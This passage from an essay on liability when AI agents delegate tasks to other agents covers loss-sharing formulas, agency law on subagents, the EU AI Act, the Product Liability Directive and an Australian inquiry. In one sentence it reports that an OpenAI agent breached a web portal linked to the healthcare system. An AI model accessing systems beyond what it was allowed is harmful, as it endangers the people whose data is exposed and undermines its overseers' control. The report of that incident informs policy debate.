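| A | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 1,960 euros |
| B | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 196 euros |
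| C | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1,764 euros |
| Total | 0.80 | 3,920 euros |

The shares add up to $\alpha_1$, which is 0.80 here, because all the other terms cancel. Sun is therefore mistaken in stating that they always add up to 1. The formula leaves 980 euros unassigned, which corresponds to the authority that the user kept. Giving the first delegator a share of $1 - \alpha_1$ would fix this.

Sun also proves that no delegate's share can exceed $1 - (1 - \bar\alpha)^k$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the largest degree in the chain. In this example the limit is 0.999 and the largest share is 0.40, so the limit is of almost no use to the parties.

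The formula divides the loss without anyone having to find the cause. But C pays 36% of the loss even if A garbled the invoice and everyone else worked perfectly. Worse, B can reduce its share to zero by handing over all its authority. If every degree is 1, C answers for everything, so B benefits from not checking C's work. A firebreak at B would instead give B a reason to check it.

Sun suggests delegating part of a decision by blending the delegate's action with a default one. This makes sense for the mix of shares in an investment portfolio, but a payment goes to one account or another, so it is also unclear what handing over 90% of a payment decision would mean. Sun has published a plan for experiments but no results.

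### What the law says about subagents

Lawyers dealt with subcontracted authority long before software agents began delegating tasks. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, summarises the principles that American courts apply. Under section 3.15, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do something the agent had agreed to do for its principal. The appointing agent needs actual or apparent authority to make the appointment, and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

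Suppose the payment company acts as the firm's agent and appoints a specialist company to route transfers. If the specialist carelessly loses 4,900 euros, the payment company is responsible to the firm for the loss, much as if it had been careless itself. This resembles the first option at a firebreak, except that it applies wherever an agent appoints a subagent. The specialist's acts can also bind the firm towards outsiders, as if the payment company had acted itself.

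The rule is easy to avoid, though. If the payment company only arranges for the firm to engage the specialist directly, the specialist is a co-agent, and the payment company does not answer for the specialist's conduct. An operator could therefore state in its terms that every delegate works directly for the customer. Some companies in a chain may not be agents in the legal sense, because an agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An ordinary service supplier's liability depends mainly on the contract.

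The doctrine applies to the firms and not the software because only a person can be an agent in law. A person here means a human being or an organisation that can hold rights and owe duties. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw. A and B are therefore tools of one firm rather than agents in law. If C splits its job among ten programs at the payment company, none of them is a subagent.

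The four hops of the invoice chain thus cross only two legal boundaries, from the firm to the payment company and from the payment company to the bank. This makes the hidden chain easier to deal with, since the firm has to identify only the company it dealt with, not every program that took part. It does not help if all the firm can find is a company name on an agent card, with no address.

### Rules in Europe and Australia

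The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. Roughly, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses it at work. Under Article 25, another company in the chain can become the provider. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If the firm started using its procurement agent to rank job applicants, it would take on a provider's duties. The original developer would have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

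The provider of a high-risk system must also have written agreements with the companies that supply its AI components, tools and services, with an exception for many free and open-source ones. The agreements must cover the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. This requirement is hard to meet when a chain forms while a task is running, since C may have found D only minutes earlier.

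The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Paying invoices is not on the list, so these duties would probably not apply to the invoice chain. The Act relies on supervision and fines and does not set up a compensation scheme.

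The revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm caused by defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim the whole loss from the product's maker, or from the component's maker if the component was integrated under the product maker's control. The makers can then divide the loss between themselves.

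The rules on evidence help claimants who cannot see inside the delegation chain. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. A claimant could therefore win without anyone establishing which agent failed.

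The firm could not use any of this to recover its 4,900 euros. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, excluding property and data used for professional purposes. Someone might have a claim if a chain of storage agents deleted their family photographs. It is less clear whether an agent that another agent found by itself would count as a component under the maker's control.

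Australia is at an earlier stage. Its parliament set up a bipartisan committee on AI in August 2026. In October the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee cited an OpenAI agent's breach of a web portal linked to the healthcare system, which happened in June but became public only in September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

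The final report followed on 24 November with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Under Recommendation 22, as Neely (2026) summarises it in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible.

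The recommendation agrees with the Restatement that software cannot be held responsible. According to Neely's summary, it does not specify which company in a chain is responsible, and it has no legal force unless the government acts on it. Neely advises companies to build records of who authorised what before the first complaint, because if they wait, they will have only the agent's account of what happened.

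### Whether one party should carry it all

Making one company liable most clearly benefits the user, who then has a single company to claim from. That company also gains a reason to check its delegates. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model agents that use people's accounts on digital platforms, and find that an agent's provider invests too little in safety when other people bear part of the harm. If the payment company has to pay for D's mistakes, it saves money by testing D, and unlike the firm, it can refuse to hire D. Making everyone responsible may help less. In the experiments on teams of agents, naming one safety lead helped more reliably than telling every agent that it was personally responsible, although companies may not behave the same way.

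However, fewer companies may be willing to act as intermediaries. A small payment company could probably not promise to cover every agent below it, so the business might go to a few large firms that can. A cautious company could also stop and ask the user every time, which would return the burden to the user. Tomašev and colleagues worry that costly assurance could become a luxury, leaving poorer users to rely on unverified agents. They want a minimum level of reliability for everyone.

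A company can also be liable for things it doesn't control. The payment company can choose D, but it cannot see inside the model that D runs on. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the companies that deploy their systems. Those companies are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. Firebreaks could make this worse if the strongest party decides where they go. A large developer could require every small customer to accept full liability.

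The objection is weaker when the liable company chooses its delegates, can limit their spending and can refuse a job. The payment company meets these conditions much better than the user does, so a firebreak at C seems reasonable if the company's liability is capped and it can recover losses from whoever caused them. Recovering losses still requires finding the cause, but the companies can dispute that after the user has been refunded.
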